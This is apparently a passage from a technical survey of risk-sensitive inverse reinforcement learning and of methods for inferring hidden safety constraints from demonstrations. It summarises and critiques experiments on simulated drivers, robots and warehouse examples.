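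Majumdar and colleagues found another way to separate the driver's cost weights from their attitude to risk. In their model, the leading car picks a new manoeuvre at regular intervals. The driver first *prepares* without knowing what it will be, then *reacts* once it has begun. The reaction involves no uncertainty, so standard IRL can estimate the cost weights from it without knowing the driver's attitude to risk. The learner uses these weights to work out how the driver would have reacted to the other possible manoeuvres, then removes the parts of the envelope that are inconsistent with how the driver prepared. But a driver who always prepares well rarely has to react to a near miss, so the reactions may provide little information about how bad a crash would be.

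Singh and colleagues let the driver look ahead over several manoeuvres, applying the risk measure at each one. The driver's plans for events that never happened are then too complicated to reconstruct, and the exact cuts become intractable, so they fix the directions of the envelope's sides in advance and adjust only the positions. They assume that drivers choose lower-risk trajectories exponentially more often, and fit the envelope and cost weights together by maximum likelihood. This version tolerates mistakes by the driver, but it no longer guarantees that the estimate contains the whole true envelope or that the predictions converge to the driver's actions.

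### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Each paper tested its method on ten people, who had to follow the leading car as closely as possible without hitting or passing it. The researchers told them which manoeuvres were possible but not how likely each was.

| | Majumdar and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Joystick | Steering wheel and pedals |
| Time between manoeuvres | 2 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
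| Possible manoeuvres | Steady, faster, slower, left, right | Steady, faster, slower, change lane |
| Chance of slowing down | 2.5% | 30% |
| Training data per person | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| People whose following distance the risk-sensitive model predicted better | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The comparison model was risk-neutral and used the true probabilities. In the joystick game, the most cautious participant dropped back just before each new manoeuvre and then closed the gap, while the boldest stayed close throughout. A countdown bar on the screen made this timing possible. Majumdar and colleagues expect that without it, cautious drivers might keep a large, constant gap.

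The risk-sensitive model cut the prediction error for the most cautious participant by 26%, from 9.1 to 6.7, but the average error across all ten people was 5.85 with the risk-sensitive model and 5.96 with the risk-neutral one. Most of the advantage was lost on one participant, whose error was 11.6 with the risk-sensitive model and 5.6 with the risk-neutral one. That person's inferred envelope covered almost every possible distribution, which Majumdar and colleagues take as a sign that the model needed more data. A method that starts by assuming worst-case caution would also be expected to err in this way.

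The results from the more realistic simulator were more consistent. The risk-sensitive model reduced the error in following distance by 2.6% to 22%, averaging about 11%. The largest improvement was for a participant who stayed about six car lengths back. When the gap fell below four car lengths, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted braking, with a probability of about 0.89, while the risk-neutral model predicted that the driver would move closer. For a participant who stayed about three car lengths back, the inferred envelope was small and unbiased, and the two models did equally well.

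### Risk-averse, wrong about the odds, or more afraid of a crash?

These results show that the extra flexibility helps to predict cautious driving, but they do not show that the drivers were risk-averse. In the joystick game, the leading car slowed so rarely that there was a 47% chance it would not slow at all in a given minute. Participants could hardly have known the odds, yet the risk-neutral model assumed that they did. A fairer comparison would use a risk-neutral model that estimates each driver's beliefs about the odds.

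For the six-car-length driver, the inferred envelope gave the leading car a 50% to 85% chance of braking, when the true figure was 30%. Because a CVaR envelope always contains the true probability, the driver may simply have overestimated how often the leading car braked. Majumdar and colleagues' most cautious participant dropped back even further than the model predicted. They suggest that this person, who had rarely seen the leading car slow down, may have overestimated how sharply it would do so.

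Singh and colleagues tested whether different cost weights alone could explain the caution. For the six-car-length driver, the risk-neutral and risk-sensitive models inferred similar weights, but the risk-sensitive model's error was 22% lower. For another participant, the risk-neutral model put 2.5 times as much weight on being too close as the risk-sensitive model did, and still predicted less well. They conclude that changing the cost cannot replace a risk measure. But both models used the same collision feature, whose cost rises gradually once the gap falls below 2.5 metres. A cost function with a very large penalty for any contact might have explained more of the caution.

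Telling drivers the odds, and then changing them, would help to distinguish the explanations. Here are three drivers who all keep a gap of 3 at the start of the earlier example:

| Driver | Gap when told braking has a 10% chance | Gap when told it has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Follows CVaR over the worst third | 3 | 5 |
| Risk-neutral, but had believed the chance was 30% | 1 | 5 |
| Risk-neutral, but gives the braking outcome 3.86 times the weight | 3 | 7.9 |

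Neither study included a test like this. Both also treat the envelope as a fixed set of probabilities, which is a problem when the odds change. A learner that had inferred an interval from 0% to 30% would still predict a gap of 3 when the chance of braking was 50%, which is bolder than the gap of 5 that a risk-neutral driver would keep.

### Letting the learner drive the leading car

Many choices in ordinary driving cut the same part of the envelope. Once the learner has trimmed the braking corner of the triangle, for example, further choices that trim it add little information. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) therefore let the learner choose the leading car's manoeuvres in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

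The direction of a cut depends on how much each outcome would cost, given the driver's action. Before each manoeuvre, the algorithm samples possible driver actions and predicts the directions of the cuts that could follow. It scores each manoeuvre by how much those directions differ from those of earlier useful cuts, then picks one at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with its score. On six simulated systems, the learner's predictions improved faster than when manoeuvres were picked with fixed probabilities, and varied less from run to run.

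The evidence from human driving is much weaker. Chen and colleagues used a driving simulator in which the leading car chose its manoeuvres with fixed probabilities. They then checked whether their algorithm would have favoured the manoeuvres that turned out to be informative. In their main example, the most important cut came when a participant kept up a high speed while closing in on the leading car. At that point the algorithm would have given acceleration a 42% chance, steady speed 38% and braking 20%. This mild preference in a single case does not show that the algorithm learns a person's attitude to risk faster.

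Chen and colleagues did not compare the two approaches directly because participants tended to change their driving style between runs to "do better". That is a sensible reason, but it casts doubt on the assumption that each driver has a stable attitude to risk that can be learned. They acknowledge that people adjust their view of the odds as they watch the leading car, whereas the model keeps the envelope fixed. Choosing the manoeuvres actively could make this mismatch worse, because the odds then change throughout the session.

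### Asking designed questions

A questionnaire can specify the losses and the odds, which removes much of the ambiguity found in driving data. Suppose a financial adviser asks a client to choose between a 50% chance of losing 50 and a 20% chance of losing 100. A client who judges by the average loss in the worst half of outcomes compares 50 with 40 and takes the second option, while a client who judges by the worst fifth compares 50 with 100 and takes the first.

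*Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) gives a way to choose such questions. The learner has a finite list of candidate attitudes, each consisting of a cost function and a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. The paper proves that, under mild technical conditions, for any two candidates there is a question whose best answer differs between them. The question must involve at least three levels of cost, because with only two, everyone prefers the option with the smaller chance of the higher cost, and the learner learns nothing about risk aversion from the answer.

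After each answer, the learner calculates every candidate's *regret*, which is how much riskier the chosen option is than the best one by that candidate's standards. A candidate's weight is proportional to exp(−k × total regret), where k sets how quickly the learner becomes confident. The learner can then ask the question that best separates the two leading candidates, or the one that separates candidates best on average. (Questions can also reduce doubt about the reward itself, which is a separate use.)

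Cheng and colleagues proved that even random questions eventually identify the right candidate. Simulations with 36 candidates needed up to 5,000 random questions, but far fewer designed ones. They accept that no client would answer hundreds of questions. A larger k gives confidence sooner, but can make the learner settle on the wrong candidate. When the losses are known, one question can be enough if it has as many options as there are candidates, although people may choose badly from a long list.

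Cheng and colleagues also tested what happens when the true attitude is not among the candidates, which were 21 evenly spaced CVaR levels from 0.1 to 0.9. The true level was 0.24. With designed questions, the learner settled on what they call the closest candidate, while with random questions it failed to decide. But 0.24 is exactly halfway between the two nearest levels, 0.22 and 0.26. Indecision was arguably the better result, because a learner that becomes certain of one of these levels gives no warning that both are wrong.

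All the respondents in these tests were simulated and never made a mistake. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats choices as noisy, because people may act inconsistently with their preferences. It also allows risk measures that are not coherent, because coherent measures leave out some attitudes people have in practice, such as concern with a particular quantile.

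### Curves from behavioural economics

Doubling every cost never changes the ranking of options under a coherent risk measure. But people may gamble with small stakes and become careful with large ones, or seek risks in some situations and avoid them in others. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) allows for this by using curves from behavioural economics, including prospect theory. In its main model, an outcome that is y better than a reference point has value k₊y^ζ₊, and one that is y worse has value −k₋y^ζ₋. If k₋ is larger than k₊, a loss counts for more than an equal gain. The exponents determine how this difference changes with the size of the gain or loss.

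They apply the curve to surprises, meaning how much better or worse a step turns out than the person's estimate of its value. If losses count double and both exponents are 1, an even chance of winning or losing 10 is worth −3.33. Winning is 13.33 better than that value, and losing is 6.67 worse, which doubles to 13.33, so the two balance. Lazzati and Metelli instead apply a utility function to the total return.

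The learner assumes Boltzmann-rational choices and adjusts the curve by gradient descent until the demonstrations are as likely as possible. This gives a few numbers, which are easier to interpret than an envelope with many sides. Singh and colleagues object that someone has to choose the form of the curve in advance, and that each adjustment requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. The ordinary prospect curve becomes infinitely steep at the reference point when an exponent is below 1, so Ratliff and Mazumdar use a slightly smoothed version that trains more reliably.

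They tested the effect of choosing the wrong type of curve in a grid world, using 10,000 runs by an agent with a prospect-theory curve. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between the learned and true policies was 0.054 when the learner fitted an exponential curve and 0.015 when it fitted the right type. Yet both learned policies had the same most likely path as the agent, so checking only that path would not have revealed that the curve was wrong.

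The larger test modeled a passenger in Washington, D.C., who decides every few minutes whether to take a ride or wait for a lower price. The travel times and price changes came from real Uber data. Waiting reduced the passenger's satisfaction, and a passenger who waited until the end had to take the ride at the final price. For passengers with various attitudes to risk, the learned probability of taking the ride was off by 1.3 percentage points or less on average.

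That accuracy is weak evidence about real passengers, because Ratliff and Mazumdar simulated the passengers using the same kinds of curve that the learner fitted. The learner also knew the reward, including how much the passengers disliked waiting. With real bookings, it would have to infer that dislike too, and an impatient passenger who accepts a high price could look just like a risk-averse one who fears the price will rise.

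## Inferring hidden constraints when the task reward is known

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) introduces a different kind of inference with an example. An agent has to reach a goal quickly, and the shortest route crosses the lower of two bridges. An expert takes the upper bridge because a lion occupies the lower one in the real world, but the learner's simulator contains no lion. A learner that knows the expert wants to arrive quickly can still conclude that something rules out the lower bridge.

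If a competent demonstrator passes up available reward, a constraint must have forbidden taking it. The learner can therefore infer the constraint without seeing anyone violate it, but only if the learner already knows the task reward and can trust the demonstrator to pursue it well.

### The constrained decision problem

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c and a budget d to the usual states, actions and rewards. The demonstrator's problem is to

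maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d.

If d is 0 and costs are never negative, the constraint is *hard*, and the demonstrator may never choose a state-action pair that has a cost. If d is positive, the constraint is *soft*, and some cost is allowed as long as the average stays within d. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the learner knows the reward and the budget d, and tries to recover c from the demonstrations. Most of the methods below look for hard constraints, but *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) recovers constraints that the demonstrator satisfies on average across runs.

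The learner needs to know the reward because many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same behaviour. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual remedy of taking the reward as given and looking for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. Anwar and colleagues argue that assuming a known reward is often realistic, because a designer can usually write down the task ("get there quickly") but not everything the agent should avoid on the way.

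### Forbidding what the demonstrator was expected to do

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) starts from the maximum entropy model of the first section. Without constraints, a run with return R has probability exp(βR)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(βR) over all possible runs. A set of constraints C gives some runs a probability of zero and removes them from the sum, so every remaining run becomes more likely. The best C is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstrated run.

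If C is unrestricted, the inferred constraints always forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time, each on a single state, action or feature. At each step they add the constraint that removes the most remaining probability, and they stop when the fit to the data improves by less than a threshold. They proved that this greedy search removes at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

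In a warehouse, a worker pushes a trolley from a loading bay to a lift, and each move costs 1. The direct aisle has three squares, A, B and C, between the bay and the lift, so it takes 4 moves. A parallel aisle takes 6. Shelves separate the two aisles, and the worker can change aisle only at the ends. With β = 1 and no constraints, the worker would take the direct aisle on 88% of trips. If all ten recorded trips use the parallel aisle, the probability of those recordings is about 6 in ten billion. Forbidding A raises that probability to 1.

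Forbidding B, C, or any combination of the three squares also explains the recordings, because every trip down the direct aisle crosses all three. All seven explanations fit equally well, however many trips the worker makes. A learner that prefers the smallest set has to choose one square arbitrarily. If it picks A and the real hazard is a weak floor at B, the robot will drive over B as soon as someone opens a side door there.

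Removing the shelves helps only if there are enough recordings. The worker can now change aisle at any square, which gives 16 routes that never double back. Suppose B is the only forbidden square and the one recorded trip uses the parallel aisle all the way. That trip has a 25% probability if B is forbidden, 32% if A is, and 100% if A and C both are. With Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1, the greedy method forbids A and C but never B. More recordings would soon correct this, because three of the four equally likely routes around B cross A, C or both.

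Scobee and Sastry observed similar errors. In a 9 by 9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, their method found most of the true constraints, and false ones became rarer with more demonstrations. They then tested it on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. The reward came from people crossing the same floor when it was empty, so the method only had to account for what had changed. It detected the obstacle but missed some of its squares and forbade three outside it. The squares it found were enough to make walking through the obstacle unlikely.

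The method requires every demonstration to obey the constraint. If the worker cuts across B even once in 1,000 recorded trips, the learner cannot forbid B.

### From squares to robots

A robot with continuous joint angles has too many states to test one at a time. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of forbidden pairs with a neural network that gives each state-action pair a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Training alternates between using reinforcement learning to find a policy that earns as much reward as it can within the current constraints and updating the network. Each update lowers the numbers for the state-action pairs in that policy's behavior and raises them for those in the demonstrations. A penalty keeps the numbers close to 1 except where the data support lowering them.

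They tested the method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which move backwards more easily than forwards. A hidden rule forbade going more than 3 units backwards. The method matched the expert's reward on both robots. It also prevented cheating in a small racing game, where an agent could score more by stepping back and forth over one reward tile than by going round the track.

The network evaluates each state-action pair separately, so it cannot represent a rule about history, such as waiting until a light has turned green. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) searches for rules of that kind, written in a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until". It combines and mutates candidate rules, and keeps those that every demonstration satisfies but the learner's earlier policies violate.

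### Reading limits from optimality conditions

Another family of methods works directly with the mathematics of constrained optimisation. At the best solution of a smooth constrained problem, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions normally hold. Suppose the worker's cost of pushing the trolley at speed v is (v − 8)², so 8 km/h is the ideal speed, and the site has an unknown limit θ. The conditions are

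- 2(v − 8) + λ = 0 (*stationarity*)
- v ≤ θ and λ ≥ 0 (*feasibility*)
- λ(v − θ) = 0 (*complementary slackness*).

The multiplier λ measures how strongly the limit constrains the worker. If the worker pushes the trolley at 5 km/h, stationarity gives λ = 6. Since λ is not zero, complementary slackness requires v = θ, so one observation is enough to infer that the limit is exactly 5 km/h.

If the worker goes at 8 km/h, λ is zero and complementary slackness holds for any θ, so a limit of 9 and a limit of 90 produce the same recording. In general, a limit that the demonstrator never reaches has a multiplier of zero, so it drops out of the stationarity condition and has no effect on behaviour. Maximum likelihood methods also miss constraints that have little effect on behaviour. Scobee and Sastry's grid had a rule against moving diagonally up and to the left, but their method never found it because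 an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make that move.

With real data, the conditions rarely hold exactly. Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, look for the constraints that minimize the error in the conditions. These methods need little data, but the user must usually supply the equations of motion and the general form of the constraint. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) allows some uncertainty about the demonstrator's cost function, but still needs the equations of motion.

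### Counterfactual KKT

In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) try to remove both requirements. Their method, Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), represents the constraint with a neural network and learns a model of how the robot moves from the demonstrations. It needs no examples of unsafe behaviour because it generates its own with that model.

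For each 24-step stretch of a demonstration, the method predicts 64 runs, each with different random noise added to the demonstrator's actions. It keeps a run if its predicted reward, plus an estimate of the reward still to come, is higher than for the original actions. It then trains the network to treat the kept runs as forbidden, while a loss based on the KKT conditions keeps the demonstrations allowed.

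Zhang and colleagues prove that a run earning more reward than the demonstration must break a constraint, provided the demonstrator is optimal and the predictions are exact. If the run broke no constraint, the demonstrator could have earned more by switching to it, so the demonstration would not have been optimal. The proof does not identify which step broke the constraint. The training loss raises the average over the whole run, so some permitted states also become suspect. In tests on five simulated robots, at least 92% of the kept runs contained a truly forbidden state, and between 75% and 100% of the states in those runs were forbidden.

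The main comparison was with ICSDICE, which also learns a constraint from recorded data. ICSDICE learned its constraint using 200,000 extra transitions from policies that might break the rules, while CF-KKT learned its constraint without them. Both methods then filtered the extra data with the learned constraint and used it to train their final policies. The table gives the average number of steps that broke the hidden rule in a run of up to 1,000 steps, with standard deviations over 10 random seeds. The last column gives the results for CF-KKT when it also had to learn the reward.

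| Robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | CF-KKT, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 ± 117.0 | 2.8 ± 0.9 | 7.1 ± 13.8 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 ± 56.1 | 15.3 ± 4.2 | 89.4 ± 40.2 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 ± 26.6 | 17.6 ± 21.2 | 65.1 ± 26.9 |
| HalfCheetah, position | 83.0 ± 58.9 | 54.3 ± 48.9 | 133.5 ± 32.7 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 ± 106.9 | 74.3 ± 56.3 | 138.0 ± 76.4 |

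Given the true reward, CF-KKT violated the constraints less often than ICSDICE on every robot, though the difference on HalfCheetah is small compared with the spread. It also earned more reward than ICSDICE on Hopper and on the Ant with limited joint speeds, but less on the other three tasks. SMODICE, an imitation method, had only 37.6 violations on Walker but earned much less reward.

In four two-dimensional mazes, a planner using the constraint CF-KKT inferred spent between 4% and 9% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. A planner that knew the true map spent up to 6% there, because its controller cut across corners.

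CF-KKT performs much worse with a learned reward, and it violated the constraints more often than ICSDICE on two of the five tasks. A reward model can predict rewards accurately but have the wrong gradient, and the KKT conditions depend on the gradient. Zhang and colleagues reduced violations on all five tasks by also training the model to match the true reward's gradient, but a designer who doesn't know the reward cannot do this.

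Fewer violations also do not mean that the method found the right constraint. For Hopper, 45% of the transitions in the extra data were truly safe, but CF-KKT accepted only 24%. Given one safe and one unsafe state, it would identify the unsafe one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of its safety on Hopper may come from rejecting so many transitions. Using only the generated runs was far worse, because the network then rejected every transition in the extra data and the policies achieved almost nothing. Using only the KKT loss usually made the network too permissive.

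The model's predictions are another weak point. In the robot tests, the noise was so large that more than half of the altered actions hit the control limits, so the model had to predict the effects of extreme actions after training only on expert driving.

### SafeQIL

SafeQIL, which Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) present in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, does not produce a list or map of constraints. A classifier estimates the probability φ that a state comes from the demonstrations, and the learner treats unfamiliar states as possibly unsafe. The reward for each step is

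φ × (task reward) + (1 − φ) × log φ.

A step with a task reward of 1 is worth about 0.89 if φ is 0.9, 0.15 if φ is 0.5, and −1.97 if φ is 0.1. The learner can therefore enter a doubtful state if enough reward lies beyond it, and it has a reason to return to familiar states.

A very large task reward could still outweigh the doubt. SafeQIL therefore adds a soft cap, which discourages the learner from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than the demonstrator's action in the most similar demonstrated state. (The printed formula selects the state with the *lowest* cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one. This is presumably a slip.)

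Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 keyboard demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. The comparison included Anwar and colleagues' method; VICRL, a variational version of that method; and SAC-GAIL, which imitates the demonstrations without using the task reward. Each cell below gives the average reward, then the average safety cost, over three random seeds.

| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL | No constraints (SAC) | Human |
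|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 7.2 / 45 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 11.9 / 34 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons with a car | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 0.1 / 98 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push a box with a car | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 0.8 / 88 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than the unconstrained learner on every task, by 30% to 92%. VICRL was safer than SafeQIL on the circle task with almost the same reward, and SAC-GAIL balanced reward and safety better on the box task. On both car tasks, SafeQIL's reward was negative, so it was avoiding harm without doing the task. The human had no violations on any task and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of them, a combination that none of the learners came close to matching.

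Not every part of SafeQIL clearly helps. Without the cap, the average cost on the goal task was 29, slightly lower than with it, but it varied much more between seeds. Adding demonstrations often made the results worse. With eight times as many, SafeQIL's cost on the goal task, measured as the mean plus one standard deviation, rose slightly above that of the unconstrained learner. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the human's strategy drifted between recording sessions, so that similar states were paired with conflicting actions. If so, these conflicts would especially harm a learner that relies on the most similar demonstration.

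Their earlier method, in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025), is even simpler. It maximises the known reward while keeping the policy close to the demonstrator's, without separately estimating what is safe.

### Does the learner need a separate constraint?

Methods like Anwar and colleagues' are slow because, for each candidate constraint, the learner has to find both a policy and the multiplier that enforces the constraint. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) instead propose using ordinary IRL to infer a penalty that is added to the known task reward. According to *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a summary of the work, constraint inference and ordinary IRL are equivalent for a broad class of constraints, and the simpler method did as well or better in simulated tests.

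Such an equivalence can arise because the constrained learner chooses both λ and c. With a zero budget, it maximises reward minus λ × c and adjusts λ until the violations stop. If every positive multiple of a candidate c is also a candidate, doubling λ has the same effect as doubling c, so the learner does not need to search for λ separately.

In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine whether a learner can build constraints into the reward, an approach they call inverse reward correction. The main argument for keeping the constraint separate is about what happens when the task changes.

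In the warehouse with shelves, any penalty above 2 for using the 4-move direct aisle makes the 6-move parallel aisle better. Suppose the learner infers a penalty of 5. A delivery then blocks the parallel aisle, and the shortest remaining route that avoids the direct aisle takes 12 moves. The robot uses the direct aisle because its 4 moves plus the penalty total only 9. A constrained learner that had kept the rule would raise λ above 8 and take the 12-move route. This is a practical consequence of Skalse and Abate's result that a weighted penalty cannot generally replace a constraint.

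Anwar and colleagues had already found that a learned penalty can transfer badly, though in the opposite direction. One of their baselines, which added a GAIL-style penalty to the known reward, did as well as their own method on the original robots. They then transferred what each method had learned on the Ant to a simpler robot and to an Ant with two disabled legs. Only their method reached the expert's performance. The baseline broke no rules but earned less reward than an agent trained without constraints, which suggests it had penalised too much of the Ant's unfamiliar behaviour.

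This experiment is only modest evidence against Hugessen and colleagues' claim, because they proposed a different algorithm with its own modifications. Papadopoulos and Vouros's results support the claim. In their experiments, SAC-GAIL had a lower cost than both versions of Anwar and colleagues' method on three of the four tasks, although it infers no constraint and doesn't use the task reward. But SAC-GAIL also used a different underlying learning algorithm, which may account for some of the difference.

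A designer could also combine the approaches by inferring the penalty with ordinary IRL and then enforcing it as a constraint in the new task. This would keep the simpler training, but the learned penalty would have to distinguish forbidden behaviour from merely unusual behaviour. With a zero budget, even a tiny penalty on a harmless square bars the agent from entering it. The designer would therefore need a threshold below which penalties are ignored, and the demonstrations may not provide enough information to set one.

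### An incomplete reward or an unskilled demonstrator

All of these methods explain lost reward by a prohibition, so they can infer a false prohibition when the demonstrator gives up reward for another reason. Suppose the warehouse's direct aisle is safe but has a rough floor, which the worker finds as tiring as 3 extra moves. The known reward counts only moves, so when the learner sees the worker repeatedly take a 6-move route instead of the 4-move route through the aisle, it infers that the aisle is forbidden. Because no benefit can outweigh a hard constraint, the robot will not leave by the aisle even if a fire closes every other route, although the worker would.

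KKT methods can allow for unknown costs. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) does this by adding unknown cost parameters to the stationarity condition. But this brings back the ambiguity that the known reward was supposed to remove. A worker who pushes the trolley at 5 km/h may be obeying a 5 km/h limit or prefer that speed.

Lack of skill causes a similar error. A new worker who doesn't know about the direct aisle will take the parallel one every time, and the learner will again infer that the direct aisle is forbidden. Assuming a noisier worker hardly helps. Even with β = 0.1, which makes the worker almost indifferent between the aisles, the probability of taking the longer one on all ten trips is only about 1 in 3,000. This is because mistakes in the model vary randomly from trip to trip, while a worker who doesn't know about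 the direct aisle makes the same mistake each time.

CF-KKT is particularly exposed to this problem because it treats every predicted improvement on the demonstrator as evidence of a prohibition. A less skilled demonstrator leaves more room for improvement, so the learner forbids more. In Papadopoulos and Vouros's circle task, the human earned 24 and the unconstrained learner 59. Some of that gap must come from staying within the boundaries and some may come from steering with a keyboard, but the demonstrations do not show how much comes from each.

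Scobee and Sastry's test with volunteers suggests a partial remedy. They compared how people walked with and without the obstacle, so a stable habit or a preference missing from the stated reward would affect both sets of recordings. A warehouse could similarly record its workers before and after a new rule. This works only for constraints that are new or that the designer can remove, and nobody should remove a real hazard just to see how people behave without it.

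## Inferring a safety preference shared by several tasks

A gardener considers damaging a flower bed as bad as losing *a* minutes, whatever the job. On an ordinary trip to the tap, the gardener walks around the bed even though crossing it would save 2 minutes, so *a* is at least 2. When a pipe bursts, the gardener runs across the bed because this saves 10 minutes of mopping up, so *a* is at most 10.

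Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide a person's reward into two parts. The learner knows the task reward R, which changes from task to task, but not the intrinsic reward θ, which stays the same. In their example of parallel parking, it is easy to reward a car for getting into the space, but a good driver also avoids boxing in the neighbouring cars.

### Learning from corrections

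In each round, the learner receives a new task, with its own reward and possibly its own transition probabilities, and proposes a policy. The person accepts the policy if its expected return under θ + R is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. Otherwise the proposal counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best policy for that task.

Suppose two penalties are unknown, *a* for crossing the flower bed and *b* for crossing the wet lawn. Each candidate is a point on a plane, and the learner acts on the central one, *a* = *b* = 5. One route to the shed crosses the bed, and the other crosses the lawn and takes 1 minute longer. The learner proposes the bed, because 5 is less than 5 + 1, but the gardener demonstrates the lawn, so *a* must be more than *b* + 1. The learner discards every candidate with *a* below *b*, which removes half of them because the line *a* = *b* runs through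 the centre.

The same argument works with any number of unknown values. Let x* and x be the occupancy measures of the demonstrated and proposed policies, and c the central candidate. The person prefers the demonstration by more than the tolerance, so (θ + R)·(x* − x) > ε. The learner chose its proposal as the best under c, so (c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0. Subtracting the second from the first removes R and leaves

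(θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε.

The true θ is therefore on a known side of a flat boundary through c. The learner encloses the remaining half in the smallest possible ellipsoid, whose centre becomes the next central candidate. With d unknown values, each mistake multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))), a reduction of at least 15% when d is 2 and about 4% when d is 10.

The cuts never remove candidates whose values are all within ε/2 of the true ones, so the volume cannot shrink forever. If every value lies between −1 and 1, the learner makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 48 mistakes for 2 unknown values and about 1,065 for 10. Amin and colleagues also proved that an adversary who chooses the tasks can force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε).

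A learner that can choose the tasks needs far fewer demonstrations. In one construction, the person can either stay in the present state or move to a reference state worth 0. The person stays if θ + R is positive, where θ is the state's unknown value and R is the reward the task adds for staying. The learner sets R separately for each state, so one demonstration covering all the states halves the range of every unknown value. Seven demonstrations are enough to find every value to within 0.01, however many states there are.

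The learner rarely has this much control over real tasks, and it has even less over disasters. To measure how much someone dreads a crash this way, it would have to offer rewards large enough to tempt them into crashing.

When the learner does not choose its tasks, it may never identify θ. If the same task returns every day, it makes one mistake and copies the demonstration from then on. The bound limits the total number of mistakes but not when they happen, and it counts a serious mistake the same as one slightly above the tolerance. The learner could work well for years and then make a dangerous mistake on a new task.

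The protocol also relies on the person to recognise a bad policy. Amin and colleagues suggest that a shortfall the person fails to notice perhaps should not count as a mistake. This is reasonable for matters of taste, but someone could approve a route with a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster many times without noticing the danger. In a more practical version, the learner acts and the person corrects individual actions, demonstrating from the state where the learner went wrong. The learner therefore makes some mistakes in the world before anyone can correct them, and the bound on the number of mistakes is larger by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

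### Mixing safe drivers

Repeated IRL treats the shared concern as a reward, which can fail when the concern is a limit, as Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. Suppose the gardener may draw from each of two wells on at most half of all days, and so must divide the days equally. In a task where the wells are equally convenient, an equal split is optimal only if both have the same penalty. In a task where the second well saves a minute, its penalty must be 1 higher than the first well's. No single set of penalties suits both tasks, even if the learner knows both task rewards.

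Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL) infers limits instead of penalties. It needs safe demonstrations, but they do not have to be optimal, and it does not need to know the task rewards. It assumes that each limit applies to the expected total of a weighted sum of known features.

Suppose the features are the share of time a driver spends speeding and the share spent too close to the car in front. Three drivers are all safe by a rule the learner does not know:

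| Driver | Time speeding | Time too close |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 18% | 4% |
| Ben | 2% | 16% |
| Cleo | 10% | 2% |

The rule has the form w₁ × speeding + w₂ × closeness ≤ ξ. If a robot drives like Ann on half of its trips and like Ben on the other half, it spends 10% of its time speeding and 10% too close. The left side of the rule is then the average of Ann's value and Ben's. Both are at most ξ, so their average is too. The robot is therefore safe under any rule of this form that Ann and Ben both obey, whatever w₁, w₂ and ξ are.

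On a graph with speeding along one axis and closeness along the other, the mixtures of all three drivers fill the triangle with the drivers at its corners. With more drivers, the mixtures fill the *convex hull*, the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. CoCoRL turns the edges of the hull into constraints, then uses constrained reinforcement learning to find the best policy for a new task. The policy does not have to copy any driver, as long as its average speeding and closeness fall inside the hull.

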